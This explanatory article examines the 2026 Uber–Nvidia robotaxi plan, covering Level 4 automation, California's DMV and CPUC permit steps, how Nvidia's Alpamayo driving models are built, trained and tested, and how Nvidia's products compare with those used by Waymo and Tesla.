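# The Uber–Nvidia robotaxi plan against Waymo and Tesla in 2026

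## What did Uber and Nvidia announce in March 2026?

On 16 March 2026 Uber, the ride-hailing company, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced that they would launch a fleet of robotaxis. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers while software does the driving. Riders will order the cars through Uber's app, and Nvidia will supply all the driving software. The companies plan to begin in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and to reach 28 cities by 2028.

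Nvidia already sold carmakers and self-driving firms the computers that run driving software, and Uber already had agreements to offer other firms' robotaxis. In March 2026, the two companies announced that Nvidia would supply the driving software too. Their joint release, *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities*, called Nvidia "a full-stack L4 software provider". Full-stack means that one supplier provides both the driving software and the design of the computer and sensors. L4 means Level 4, a grade of automation.

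Two competitors are already in the first two cities. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sells driverless rides in both, and Tesla has begun to run robotaxis that it builds itself. Reuters' *Uber, Nvidia plan robotaxi rollout in 28 cities starting next year* (2026) describes Waymo as the early leader and Tesla as a company whose factories and money could reshape the market.

### Level 4, and who is still in the car

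The car industry grades automation from 0 to 5 on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the car drives itself in some conditions, and a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over when alerted. At Level 4 the system does all the driving within a defined area and set of conditions, and nobody has to be ready to take over. If something fails, or the car reaches the edge of those conditions, the system brings it to a safe stop by itself. Level 5 would work the same way, with no limits on where or when.

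California has written these ideas into law. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), calls the limits an "operational design domain", which can cover weather, time of day and type of road, and the safe stop a "minimal risk condition".

The level describes what the system is designed to do, so a Level 4 car can still carry a safety operator, an employee who can take control during testing or in the early months of a service. Under California's rules, the car is still an autonomous test vehicle with that person aboard. A car is driverless only when no company employee is in it to take over. Tesla calls this "unsupervised".

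Driverless cars still rely on remote assistants, staff outside the car who provide guidance when it is stuck or its software is uncertain how to proceed. The DMV distinguishes remote assistants, who can give the car information or a new goal, from remote drivers, who steer and brake it in real time. A company can therefore use remote assistants every day and still run a Level 4 service, because the software is still driving.

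### Four jobs, and who does them

A robotaxi business involves four jobs. The first is writing the driving software, which detects what is on the road, plans a path and controls the car. The second is building the vehicle. The third is operating the fleet, which means charging, cleaning and repairing the cars and staffing the remote assistance desk. The fourth is finding riders.

| Job | Waymo | Tesla | Uber–Nvidia plan |
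|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Waymo | Tesla | Nvidia |
| Vehicle | Outside carmakers; Waymo adds sensors and computers | Tesla | Outside carmakers, not named in March |
| Fleet operation | Waymo, with contractors | Tesla | Not stated in March |
| Finding riders | Waymo, mostly through its own app | Tesla, through its own app | Uber |

Tesla does all four jobs in-house, and Waymo does most of them. Uber and Nvidia have each taken one. Carmakers will make the vehicles, but Uber and Nvidia have not announced who will run the fleet, the job that takes the most daily labour.

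### The plan in the companies' own words

On the same day as the joint release, Nvidia also described the plan in one paragraph of a longer release for GTC, its developer conference. Most of that release was about carmakers that had adopted DRIVE Hyperion, Nvidia's reference design for a car's computers, sensors and networking. In the GTC release, NVIDIA (2026) promised a fleet "entirely powered by the full-stack NVIDIA DRIVE AV software", which is Nvidia's own driving software. The cars will also use Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of driving models that reason in words, and Nvidia's Halos safety system.

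The companies plan three phases in each city. Cars first collect data on local streets, which Nvidia uses to train Alpamayo on the city's driving habits. The second phase is an "operator-led launch", in the joint release's words, with safety operators in the cars. The third is driverless Level 4 service. The companies did not say how long any phase will last or specify a test that a city must pass before the operators leave.

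The 2028 goal of 28 cities is explicitly for driverless operations. For Los Angeles and San Francisco, the companies don't specify a phase. They say only that they will "launch" in 2027, and they use that word for the phase with human operators. Uber and Nvidia could therefore meet the 2027 date with a person in every driver's seat.

The two releases also differ in small ways. The joint release lists San Francisco, while Nvidia's lists the San Francisco Bay Area, which includes Oakland and San Jose and is a far larger area to drive. Nvidia's release also refers to 28 "markets" in its summary but 28 "cities" in its text. These differences may be unintentional, but a market can include several cities, so anyone tracking progress toward 28 will need to know which term applies.

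The companies left out much of what an investor or a city official would need to estimate the plan's cost. They named no car model and promised only "leading OEMs" (carmakers). Nvidia named BYD, Geely and Nissan in its release as builders of Level 4 cars on Hyperion, but it did not say that any of them would supply the Uber fleet, and the Nissan cars will run software from Wayve, a British company that competes with Nvidia in driving software. The companies gave no fleet size, so the plan for 28 cities could involve a few hundred cars or tens of thousands. They did not disclose who will own the cars, who will pay for them or how the partners will divide the fares. They named two of the 28 cities and said only that the rest are in North America, Europe, Australia and Asia.

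Strictly, "by 2028" means before that year begins, which would give the companies six to twelve months after the first launch to open 26 more cities. If it means by the end of 2028, they have eighteen months to two years. The companies don't specify which they mean in either release, and the earlier deadline would require them to open cities two to three times as fast.

Nvidia also attached a disclaimer that its statements about products in development should not "be interpreted as a commitment, promise, or legal obligation", and that release and timing remain at its sole discretion. American technology companies routinely include such language in their announcements, so it is no sign that Nvidia privately doubts the plan. Still, outsiders should treat the dates as a statement of intent.

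### The 100,000 cars of October 2025

Press reports have sometimes merged the March announcement with a larger, less specific one that Uber and Nvidia made five months earlier. On 28 October 2025 Nvidia unveiled Hyperion 10, a version of the reference design for Level 4 cars, and the companies set a target of 100,000 vehicles built around it for Uber's network. According to Nvidia's text, carried in GamesBeat's *Robotaxis go mainstream*, a car with this hardware can host "any compatible autonomous-driving software". The agreement covered the computer and sensors but did not specify whose software would drive the cars.

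Under the plan, Stellantis, the carmaker behind Jeep, Fiat and Peugeot, would be among the first to deliver, supplying Uber with at least 5,000 robotaxis in the United States and abroad. According to Transport Topics' *Uber to Deploy 100,000 Nvidia-Powered Robotaxis*, Uber agreed to handle all operations for those cars, including remote assistance, charging, cleaning, maintenance and customer support. Stellantis would work on the hardware with Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, and aimed to start production in 2028.

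The public details of the Stellantis deal included a carmaker, a minimum number of cars and a fleet operator, which is more than the March releases offered. But those details cannot fill the gaps in the March plan for the first two cities, because the Stellantis cars go into production in 2028 and the Los Angeles service is due to open in early 2027.

Other companies' software is to drive many of the 100,000 cars. Nuro, a Californian self-driving firm, is to drive up to 35,000 of them, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads*. Its system goes into the Gravity, an electric SUV made by Lucid. NVIDIA (2026) added in a June release that Uber would take in several more Hyperion-based fleets, including one in Munich with the driving-software company Autobrains. None of these cars is part of the March 2026 plan, although all of them have Nvidia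 computers.

Nvidia has since blurred the distinction between cars that its software drives and cars that use its computer but run other companies' software. In a later blog post, *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, the company wrote that Uber was scaling its fleet of Hyperion cars "with plans to reach 28 cities by 2028", then listed fourteen partners, including Nuro, Waabi, Wayve and Zoox, which all write their own driving software. A reader could fairly conclude that any Hyperion car on Uber's app counts towards the 28. In March the companies had promised 28 cities with cars that Nvidia's software drives, which is much harder to deliver. "Nvidia-powered" fits both kinds of car, so it is best read as describing only the computer.

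### The permits California requires

Both of the first two cities are in California, where a robotaxi company answers to two state agencies. The DMV decides whether an automated car may use public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them. For the second purpose a company needs the licence that charter and limousine firms hold, at a fee of $1,000 or $1,500, and on top of it a permit for one of four passenger programmes. CPUC (2024) guidance matches these programmes to the DMV's permits. Together with the rules that the DMV adopted in April 2026, it gives this order:

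1. The DMV's drivered testing permit allows tests on any public road in the state with a safety operator in the driver's seat.
2. The CPUC's drivered pilot permit is open to a company after 30 days of driving under that DMV permit. The company may then carry members of the public, with the operator aboard and without charging.
3. The DMV's driverless testing permit lets the company take the operator out. It must first complete 50,000 test miles with one.
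4. The CPUC's driverless pilot permit allows free public rides in those empty-fronted cars, again after 30 days, and requires a plan for passenger safety.
5. The DMV's deployment permit ends the testing stage. For a car that needs nobody in the driver's seat, the company must complete 50,000 miles under the driverless testing permit and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
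6. The CPUC's driverless deployment permit finally allows fares. The company needs another 30 days on the road under its DMV deployment permit, a passenger safety plan and a "Tier 3 advice letter", a formal request that the CPUC's staff review before the commissioners vote.

The CPUC's checklist for the last permit does not include a pilot permit, so a company could in principle skip the free rides, but not the driverless testing. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must test with a safety driver, then without a driver, before applying for commercial service.

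The mileage requirement looks easier to meet than the safety case. Twenty cars that each cover 100 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in 25 days. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the miles to cover the whole area in which the company means to operate, so a company that applies for Los Angeles and San Francisco together has to test in both. The time needed for the safety case can't be calculated so simply. It must cover the hardware, the behaviour of the AI, cybersecurity and daily operations, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to judge it. Certain later changes to a deployment permit require another 25,000 miles and an updated safety case.

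A company can charge for rides with a safety operator aboard only if it has a separate CPUC permit for drivered deployment, which in turn requires a DMV deployment permit. With only testing permits, it must offer rides for free. If Uber and Nvidia begin their "operator-led launch" in Los Angeles in early 2027 without a deployment permit, they will not be able to charge passengers.

Nuro's progress gives an idea of the pace. Awan (2026) reported that it obtained its DMV driverless testing permit in April 2026 and its CPUC drivered pilot permit in May, but still could not charge passengers. By 23 October 2026, Nvidia and Tesla Robotaxi LLC were among the 26 companies permitted to test with a safety driver (California DMV, 2026). In The Rideshare Guy's *How the CPUC Handles AV Permits, Data, and Enforcement*, CPUC official Pat Tsen explained why the commission did not regard Tesla's ride service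 in the state as an autonomous vehicle service. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists Waymo as holding the driverless deployment permit, the highest level.

The silence about ownership matters legally because Uber is not on the DMV's list. The CPUC's guidance requires an applicant to hold the matching DMV permit and to own or lease the cars it registers for service. In the Nuro programme, the software company holds both kinds of permit. Under the March plan, the permit holder could be Nvidia, which has no history of running taxis, or a carmaker. The commission knows that its rules fit such alliances poorly, or at least need another look. The rulemaking it opened in August 2025 includes partnerships between self-driving operators and other licensed passenger carriers in its scope (CPUC, 2025).

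Other California rules also changed in 2026. Under the DMV's April regulations, a company must answer calls from police and fire crews within 30 seconds, and when emergency officials close off an area electronically, it must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, and the manufacturer then has 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech. The DMV can also limit a company's fleet size, speed, territory or operation in bad weather. A new state law, SB 1246, adds local fines of up to $10,000 for a robotaxi that blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes and requires stronger operator support from 2028, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). Complying with these rules requires staff on duty at all hours, a job that Uber and Nvidia left unassigned.

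The CPUC may change its own rules too. In September 2026 Commissioner Matthew Baker circulated a draft decision, which has no force until the commission votes on it, on 8 October at the earliest. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) would let companies in the driverless pilot serve airports that consent, and would make the operating areas of more programmes public. A company that extends its area would not have to repeat the 30 days of driving, which would help anyone expanding from one Californian city to another. But a company that adds a new type of car to a paid driverless service would have to file a new safety plan and wait for approval before carrying passengers in it. Uber and Nvidia, which have promised a fleet from several carmakers, would need that approval for each new model, while Waymo and Tesla choose their own models and can limit how many they use.

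## How does Nvidia's software drive a car?

Nvidia's software has to turn sensor readings into steering, braking and acceleration about ten times a second. The hardest part is choosing where to go, and Nvidia developed the Alpamayo models to do this. They take in video and produce a path for the next few seconds, along with a short written reason for it. The paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the first model, which Nvidia renamed Alpamayo 1 in January 2026. The company released Alpamayo 1.5 in March and the much larger Alpamayo 2 Super in August.

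### The sensors, the computer and the model that fits in the car

Nvidia's Hyperion 10 design has 14 cameras, nine radars, one lidar and 12 ultrasonic sensors, according to GamesBeat. Cameras pick up colour, signs and lane markings. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves, lidar measures distance with laser pulses, and ultrasonic sensors detect objects within a few metres of the car. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Carmakers can change Nvidia's set of sensors, so the cars on Uber's app may not match it exactly.

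Two DRIVE AGX Thor computers process the sensor readings. Nvidia rates each at more than 2,000 trillion operations a second with coarse four-bit numbers, or 1,000 trillion with eight-bit numbers.

In an August 2026 fact page, NVIDIA (2026) describes its published Alpamayo models as "teacher" models for data centres. Engineers use a teacher to train a smaller "student" to imitate its outputs, which is called distillation, and the student runs on the car's Thor computer. Alpamayo 2 Super, one of the teachers, has 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. In Nvidia's seven-camera test it needed about 70 gigabytes of memory, more than the 64 on a Thor. Nvidia expected the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around late 2026 or early 2027, at most a few months before the planned launch in Los Angeles. The published test scores are for the teachers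 and research versions of them, so the student that drives an Uber car may do worse.

### One decision at a lane closure

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres a second, about 22 miles an hour, and cones ahead take up the left side of its lane. By default, Alpamayo 1.5 receives video from four cameras, two facing ahead (one wide, one telephoto) and one facing each side. According to the model card, NVIDIA's technical summary of the software, each camera supplies four frames a tenth of a second apart, which the processor shrinks to 320 by 576 pixels. The model also receives the car's position and heading at 16 recent moments, along with navigation instructions as text. *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives the example "turn left in 200m". Developers can add other written instructions. The model does not receive radar or lidar data, so in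 a Hyperion car those sensors must serve other parts of the system.

All this first goes to a vision-language model, a network that handles both pictures and text. It converts the pictures into tokens, the numerical units of a language model, and then generates a short text. For a roadworks scene in the *Alpamayo-R1* paper, the text described the car as "nudging to the right to avoid construction barriers and maintain a clear path". Nvidia calls this text a Chain of Causation because it links a driving decision to its cause in the scene.

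A second, smaller network, the action expert, generates the path. It outputs 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. Each pair consists of an acceleration, *a*, and a curvature, *κ*, which measures how tightly the car turns. The expert starts from random values and refines them in five or ten steps. Simple mechanics then convert the pairs into positions on the road. For each tenth of a second, with speed *v* and heading *θ*:

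- new *v* = *v* + 0.1 × *a*
- new *θ* = *θ* + 0.1 × *κ* × *v* + 0.005 × *κ* × *a*

A curvature of 0.01 per metre describes a circle with a radius of 100 metres. A car following it at a steady 10 metres a second turns by 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, every tenth of a second. After one second the car has moved half a metre to the right. A second of the opposite curvature leaves it pointing in its original direction, one metre to the right of its old line, which may be enough to clear the cones. A controller works out the steering and pedal commands needed to follow the path, and the cycle repeats with new video.

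If the cones close the whole lane, the car has to find a gap in the next lane and move over, which requires a view of traffic coming from behind. None of Alpamayo 1.5's four default cameras faces backwards. Alpamayo 2 Super accepts up to seven cameras for a 360-degree view, and Nvidia lists merges and lane changes among its reasons for widening the view.

### How Nvidia trains the model

Much of the training is imitation. Nvidia trained the first model to predict what the human driver did next, using 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities. Imitation works less well for rare events because the recordings contain few examples to copy. Nvidia's researchers therefore added written reasons to the recordings, which might help the model apply what it learned from one lane closure to another.

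Earlier datasets also included written reasons for the driver's actions, but many were poor. Labellers sometimes advised caution without naming an action, or mentioned irrelevant details such as sunny weather. Because they had watched the whole clip, they also sometimes cited events that had not yet happened when the driver acted.

Nvidia's labelling procedure starts from a moment about half a second before the driver changes course or speed. The labeller watches the two seconds before that moment and marks what could matter, such as cones or a narrowing lane. The labeller watches the next six seconds only after marking these, then picks the driver's decision from a fixed list that distinguishes a nudge within the lane, a brief crossing of the line and a full lane change. The written reason for the decision must be based on what the labeller marked in the first step.

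People produced about a tenth of the labels, and AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 produced the rest by similar steps, with the car's recorded path as an extra clue. The researchers also had GPT-5 grade labels through true-or-false questions, and its grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time. They needed that comparison because a model that grades its own labels can repeat its mistakes. No one could ask the original drivers what they had noticed, so each label is an informed guess about a cause.

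The model first learns to predict the driver's accelerations and turns. It then learns from 700,000 labelled clips to generate a reason before the path. Training the action expert involves blending a driver's recorded controls, *a*, with random noise, *ε*, in the proportion *t*·*a* + (1 − *t*)·*ε*. The network learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recorded controls. On the road, it starts with pure noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps. This method, called flow matching, generated a path in under 9 milliseconds, while generating it token by token took 222 milliseconds. It also gave a smoother ride, with 97% of its paths staying within a comfortable range of acceleration, compared with 44% for a token-by-token model.

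After imitation training, the model's driving did not always match its text. In one example the text described stopping at a stop sign and then moving off, but the path stopped halfway and never resumed. To fix this, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The model generates several answers to the same scene, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. A large reasoning model marks each text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. A simpler program translates the path into motions such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and gives one point if both speed and steering match the text, and zero otherwise. A third score penalises collisions, jerky motion and distance from the human driver's path.

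The researchers tried these rewards in several combinations on a small model with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Average path error | Grade for the text (0–5) | Match of text and path (0–1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reward for the text | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With rewards for text and match | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
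| With rewards for text, match and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When the researchers rewarded only the text, the explanations improved but the path matched them less often. The reward for matching reversed that decline, and the safety reward cut close encounters to little more than half their original rate. In the roadworks scene, the model's text before reinforcement learning described ordinary driving behind a red car and left out the barriers. Afterwards, it included both the barriers and the move to the right.

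### Tests on recordings and in rebuilt streets

The simplest test measures how far the model's path through a recorded scene lies from the human driver's. On difficult scenes, the average distance was 0.868 metres for Alpamayo-R1 and 0.994 metres for a version that Nvidia trained without written reasons, an improvement of about 12%. On ordinary scenes, the improvement was about 5%. These figures count only the closest of the model's six proposed paths. A car can follow only one path, and the average error for the most likely one was about two metres. Both models are Nvidia's, so the test measures the effect of the written reasons but doesn't compare Nvidia's software with Waymo's or Tesla's.

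A recording also can't show what would have happened if the car had done something else. Nvidia developed NuRec for this purpose. It rebuilds real streets in three dimensions from the recordings of cars that drove through them. NuRec represents a street as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs, a technique called Gaussian splatting, and adjusts them until the rendered pictures match the original video. It can then render the street from places where no camera has been. AlpaSim, Nvidia's simulator, sends these pictures to the driving model, moves a simulated car along the path the model returns, and renders the view from the new position. If the car drifts towards the cones, they appear closer in the next picture.

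Nvidia promotes NuRec as a way to test rare situations without building virtual worlds by hand. The company has published more than 1,500 rebuilt scenes, but at about 20 seconds each they total little over eight hours of driving. They also have limits that matter at a lane closure. The *Alpamayo-R1* tests excluded failures more than four metres from the recorded route, barely more than the width of an American freeway lane, to avoid counting failures caused by errors in the simulated images. Other road users repeated their recorded movements, so no driver in the next lane would slow down to let the car in or speed up to keep it out. AlpaGym, a newer Nvidia tool for training in simulation, has traffic that reacts.

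Nvidia tested the first model on 75 of these scenes, chosen for their difficulty. The car left the drivable area in 11% of them, compared with 17% for the version without reasons. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, but the margins of error were two to three points, so that difference could be chance. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When the researchers left out close encounters that were not the car's fault, the two versions were almost level, at 0.87 and 0.86. The reasons seem to have helped the car stay on the road, but these results offer little evidence that they helped it avoid other road users. On its fact page, Nvidia credits the model with 35% fewer close encounters, but in the paper 35% is the reduction in leaving the road, and close encounters fell by 25%.

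The 2026 models score better. On 913 rebuilt scenes, Alpamayo 1 scored 0.73, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 1.37 and Alpamayo 2 Super scored 1.50. The paper defines this score as kilometres between incidents, but Nvidia's fact page calls it a composite with no published external definition, so the later numbers may not be distances. Most of the gain came with version 1.5, and the margins of error for the two newest models overlap. Alpamayo 2 Super is more than three times the size of version 1.5, and Nvidia's technical post on it reports an average path error on difficult recordings that is half a centimetre lower, at 0.911 metres against 0.916.

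More recordings may help just as little. In the 2025 paper, going from 100,000 to 500,000 clips cut the error by 13%, but going from there to two million cut it by less than 1%. The researchers kept the amount of training fixed, which may have held the larger sets back. Still, the result fits Nvidia's focus on simulation. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to swap robotics' data problem for a compute problem* (2026), Nvidia wants progress to depend more on how much computing a developer buys and less on how many cars it has collecting data. NuRec only partly achieves this, because someone must first drive down a street and record it. Supplying those recordings is one use for the data that Uber and Nvidia plan to collect in each city.

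Response time limits how much text the model can generate. Alpamayo-R1 took 99 milliseconds to turn pictures into a path, during which a car at 30 miles an hour travels 1.3 metres. Generating 40 tokens of reasoning took about 70 of those milliseconds, and the version without reasoning took 29 milliseconds in total. Nvidia measured these times on a workstation graphics card, not on a Thor, so response times in an Uber car may differ. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), a study of the published code by outside researchers, identifies path generation as the main remaining delay once the reasoning is streamlined. Nvidia's researchers suggest that a future model could generate reasoning only in critical or ambiguous situations.

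### Is the written reason the cause of the action?

Nvidia promotes the written reasons as a way to audit driving decisions. An engineer investigating a crash could read the model's stated reason for moving left. But a model can produce a plausible reason and a good path without the reason causing the path, much as a person can act on habit and explain it afterwards. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models that generate reasons, treats this as the field's central challenge.

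Alpamayo's design allows the problem. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert draws on the first network's full internal record, which includes the pictures and the car's past motion as well as the text. The path therefore doesn't have to depend on the text. If the pictures alone are enough to predict what a human driver would do, training may teach the action expert to rely on them.

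Two results give Nvidia some support, though each has another possible explanation. Reinforcement learning raised the match between text and path from 0.62 to 0.85, but the two could match because both follow from the same pictures. The model that learned from written reasons also planned better than the one that did not, but the reasons may have helped during training, by directing the model to the relevant parts of a scene, even if the text has little effect on the road.

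*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested how much written reasoning affects the path a model generates in four driving models, including Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. The researchers kept the camera images the same and changed the model's text before it generated a path. Some edits reversed the decision, so that "nudge left" became "nudge right". Others inserted a reason from a different scene, replaced the text with meaningless filler or deleted it. Since any new wording might move the path a little, the researchers also rephrased each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted that effect. Changing the meaning of the text moved the path only slightly compared with blanking out the cameras. This held for all four models, although Nvidia had trained version 1.5 with reinforcement learning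 to make its text and actions agree.

If the path hardly changes when the stated reason does, the reason is poor evidence of why the car acted. A defender of Nvidia could reply that a safe car should behave this way, because the path ought to follow the cameras if somebody changes the text to "accelerate" while a pedestrian is on the crossing. Blanking the cameras is also a drastic step, so changing the text could have a much smaller effect that still matters. This defense is reasonable on safety, but it gives up most of the claim that the stated reasons explain the car's driving.

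A broader test, *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car and what would happen if those things changed. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Across models, there was no correlation between giving good answers and producing good paths under changed conditions.

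Engineers can still search the texts for roadworks scenes or for cases where the model failed to mention a barrier. But on present evidence, the car's explanations should carry little weight in the safety case that California requires. These studies also did not test the smaller student models that will run in cars, where the link could be stronger or weaker.

### Why a conventional system runs beside the model

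Nvidia runs a conventional perception and planning system beside its learned model because nobody can fully check the model by reading its output. In a conventional system, one program detects objects, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a path under rules that engineers have written. Engineers can test each part separately and trace a fault to it. They gave up that advantage when they moved to a single network that learns the whole task, but gained better handling of situations that no rule covers.

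If the learned model overlooks a barrier, as Nvidia's did before reinforcement learning, a separate system that uses radar or lidar could still detect a solid object ahead and brake. Two systems with different methods and sensors are less likely to miss the same thing. But the second system may stop the car before a lane closure without finding a way around it, and the robotaxi would block the road until remote assistants helped.

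The checks are part of Halos, whose in-car software, Halos OS, has three layers. The bottom layer is DriveOS, an operating system certified to ASIL D, the strictest grade in the car industry's standard for electronic failures. The middle layer is safety middleware, which connects DriveOS to the programs that run on it. The top layer holds safety applications, including an "active safety stack" that Nvidia described in its March release as part of the "guardrails" for AI that reasons. Nvidia advertises that stack as good enough to earn five stars under the NCAP programmes, which rate new cars for safety.

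ASIL D covers faults in the electronics and their software, but the model can choose a bad path even when the computer running it works perfectly. NCAP ratings are for cars with human drivers. The March release does not explain what happens when the learned model's output conflicts with the guardrails, for instance whether the conventional system can take over driving or only brake. This is among the most important design details for a robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat.

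NVIDIA (2026) says on its Halos page that the system covers the computers used for training and simulation as well as those used for driving. Its inspection lab examines partners' products, and engineers can use Alpamayo's written reasons in their safety checks. Using the reasons this way depends on the link between reason and action, which Manalu and colleagues found to be weak.

### What the software has done on public roads

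Nvidia's driving software has its main commercial record in Mercedes-Benz cars. The two companies have built a system that assists the driver from one address to another through city streets. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) quotes Jörg Burzer, the carmaker's chief technology officer, calling it Mercedes's first such system "for the western world". It gives Nvidia experience with junctions, pedestrians and roadworks in cars that customers drive. But the driver still watches the road and corrects mistakes, so even millions of smooth trips would not show how well the software drives without supervision.

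Level 4 is still a goal for the partners. In October 2026 they extended their agreement to include Level 4 "robolimousines" and spoke of highly automated driving "in the next decade". *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (Anderson, 2026) also describes Mercedes' adoption of Nvidia's computer as a step towards Level 4.

Nvidia has also tested Alpamayo itself on the road. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper describes a test car that drove through city streets "without human intervention", including an intersection where it stopped at a red light, waited for green and turned. The paper does not give the location, the number of miles or trips, or how often a person had to step in on other drives. The test therefore shows that the model can control a real car, but it provides little evidence of how reliably it does so. In October 2026, Nvidia held a California permit to test with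 a safety driver.

Downloads are also weak evidence of road experience. Developers had downloaded Alpamayo models more than 600,000 times by August 2026, but Marco Pavone, who directs Nvidia's research on self-driving cars, has cautioned against treating downloads as confirmed use in production. A separate robotaxi programme for Bolt, a European ride-hailing company, is also at an early stage. It starts with data collection in Madrid in 2027, according to *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* (Lambert, 2026).

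Neither the *Alpamayo-R1* paper nor Nvidia's March and June releases on Hyperion give the number of miles Nvidia's software has driven with nobody ready to take over. Without that figure, outsiders cannot calculate the software's driverless crash rate or compare it with Waymo's.

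## Why does Nvidia now sell a whole driving system as well as chips?

Nvidia sells three things to companies that develop self-driving cars. The first is data-centre computing, which engineers use to train driving models and test them in simulation. The second is the computer in the car, sold alone or as part of the Hyperion design, which includes sensors. The third and newest is the driving software.

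Nvidia's driving software runs on Nvidia's car computer, so a customer that buys the software also buys the computer. A customer that doesn't buy the software can train its models on Nvidia's chips and design its own car computer, or buy Nvidia's computer and write its own software.

Nvidia began offering its DRIVE AV software widely in June 2025, nine months before the Uber announcement. In *NVIDIA DRIVE Full-Stack Autonomous Vehicle Software Rolls Out*, Nvidia's head of automotive, Xinzhou Wu, announced that the software was "in full production" and offered it to carmakers, truck makers, robotaxi companies and startups.

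### Who buys what

Most of Nvidia's robotaxi customers buy the computer and write their own software. *Nvidia says major robotaxi programmes use its stack* (Veloso, 2026) lists many of them. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, uses Nvidia's computer in its cars and Nvidia's cloud systems for training and simulation. Pony.ai of China and Waabi of Canada use Nvidia's Thor chip, as does the Lucid car that Nuro's software will drive for Uber. Tensor, a startup with its own Level 4 car, puts eight Thors in each one, compared with two in Hyperion 10. Hyperion's specification may still be changing, since Veloso lists three lidars, while Nvidia's October 2025 text listed one.

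The software has fewer customers than the chips. Mercedes uses it for driver assistance in the CLA saloon, and is working with Nvidia and Uber on a robotaxi version of the larger S-Class that would run Nvidia's Level 4 software. Nvidia has not said that this car is part of the 28-city plan, but it combines the same Uber app and Nvidia software. Counterpoint Research's *Nvidia Advances Frontier of Level 4 Autonomous Driving* also lists Lucid, for its forthcoming models, and Stellantis, for robotaxis based on a medium-sized van and a small-car platform.

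Stellantis also shows that a carmaker can run another company's software on Nvidia's computer. By September 2026 it was developing driverless services with Uber and Wayve on Hyperion, according to Veloso. It may use Nvidia's software in some vehicles and Wayve's in others, or it may have decided against Nvidia's, but Nvidia sells the computer in either case.

### What Waymo and Tesla use

Waymo writes its own driving software and can use its sister company Google's technology to train it. In 2018 Waymo described training its networks on Google's TPUs, AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. In February 2026 it presented a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes, so it also has an alternative to Nvidia's simulation tools.

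It is harder to identify whose processors run Waymo's cars. Intel announced in 2017 that its processors were in Waymo's Chrysler minivans, and Waymo has since said it uses chips of its own design in its sixth-generation cars. But Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at GTC in March 2025 that Waymo used Nvidia computers both in data centres and in the car. These accounts can all be true, because a robotaxi can contain processors from several makers. Huang was describing his own company's sales and gave no model, quantity or function for the Nvidia parts, so his remark doesn't establish that an Nvidia processor runs the driving software in today's Waymo cars.

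Tesla installed Nvidia computers in its cars from 2016 and replaced them in 2019 with a computer of its own design. It still trains on Nvidia's chips, and at the end of 2024 it reported a cluster of about 50,000 of them at its Texas factory. Veloso also lists Tesla as a customer for training.

In September 2026 Nvidia claimed that every major robotaxi programme operating at commercial scale used parts of its technology. It divides that technology into computers for training, for simulation and for the car, so a company that uses Nvidia only for training still counts. Sorting the programmes by product gives a less uniform picture:

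| Programme | Data-centre computing | Computer in the car | Driving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Google's chips; some Nvidia, according to Huang | Waymo's design; Nvidia's part in it unclear | Waymo |
| Tesla | Nvidia, for training | Tesla | Tesla |
| Zoox | Nvidia | Nvidia | Zoox |
| Lucid–Nuro, for Uber | Not stated | Nvidia | Nuro |
| Uber–Nvidia plan | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |

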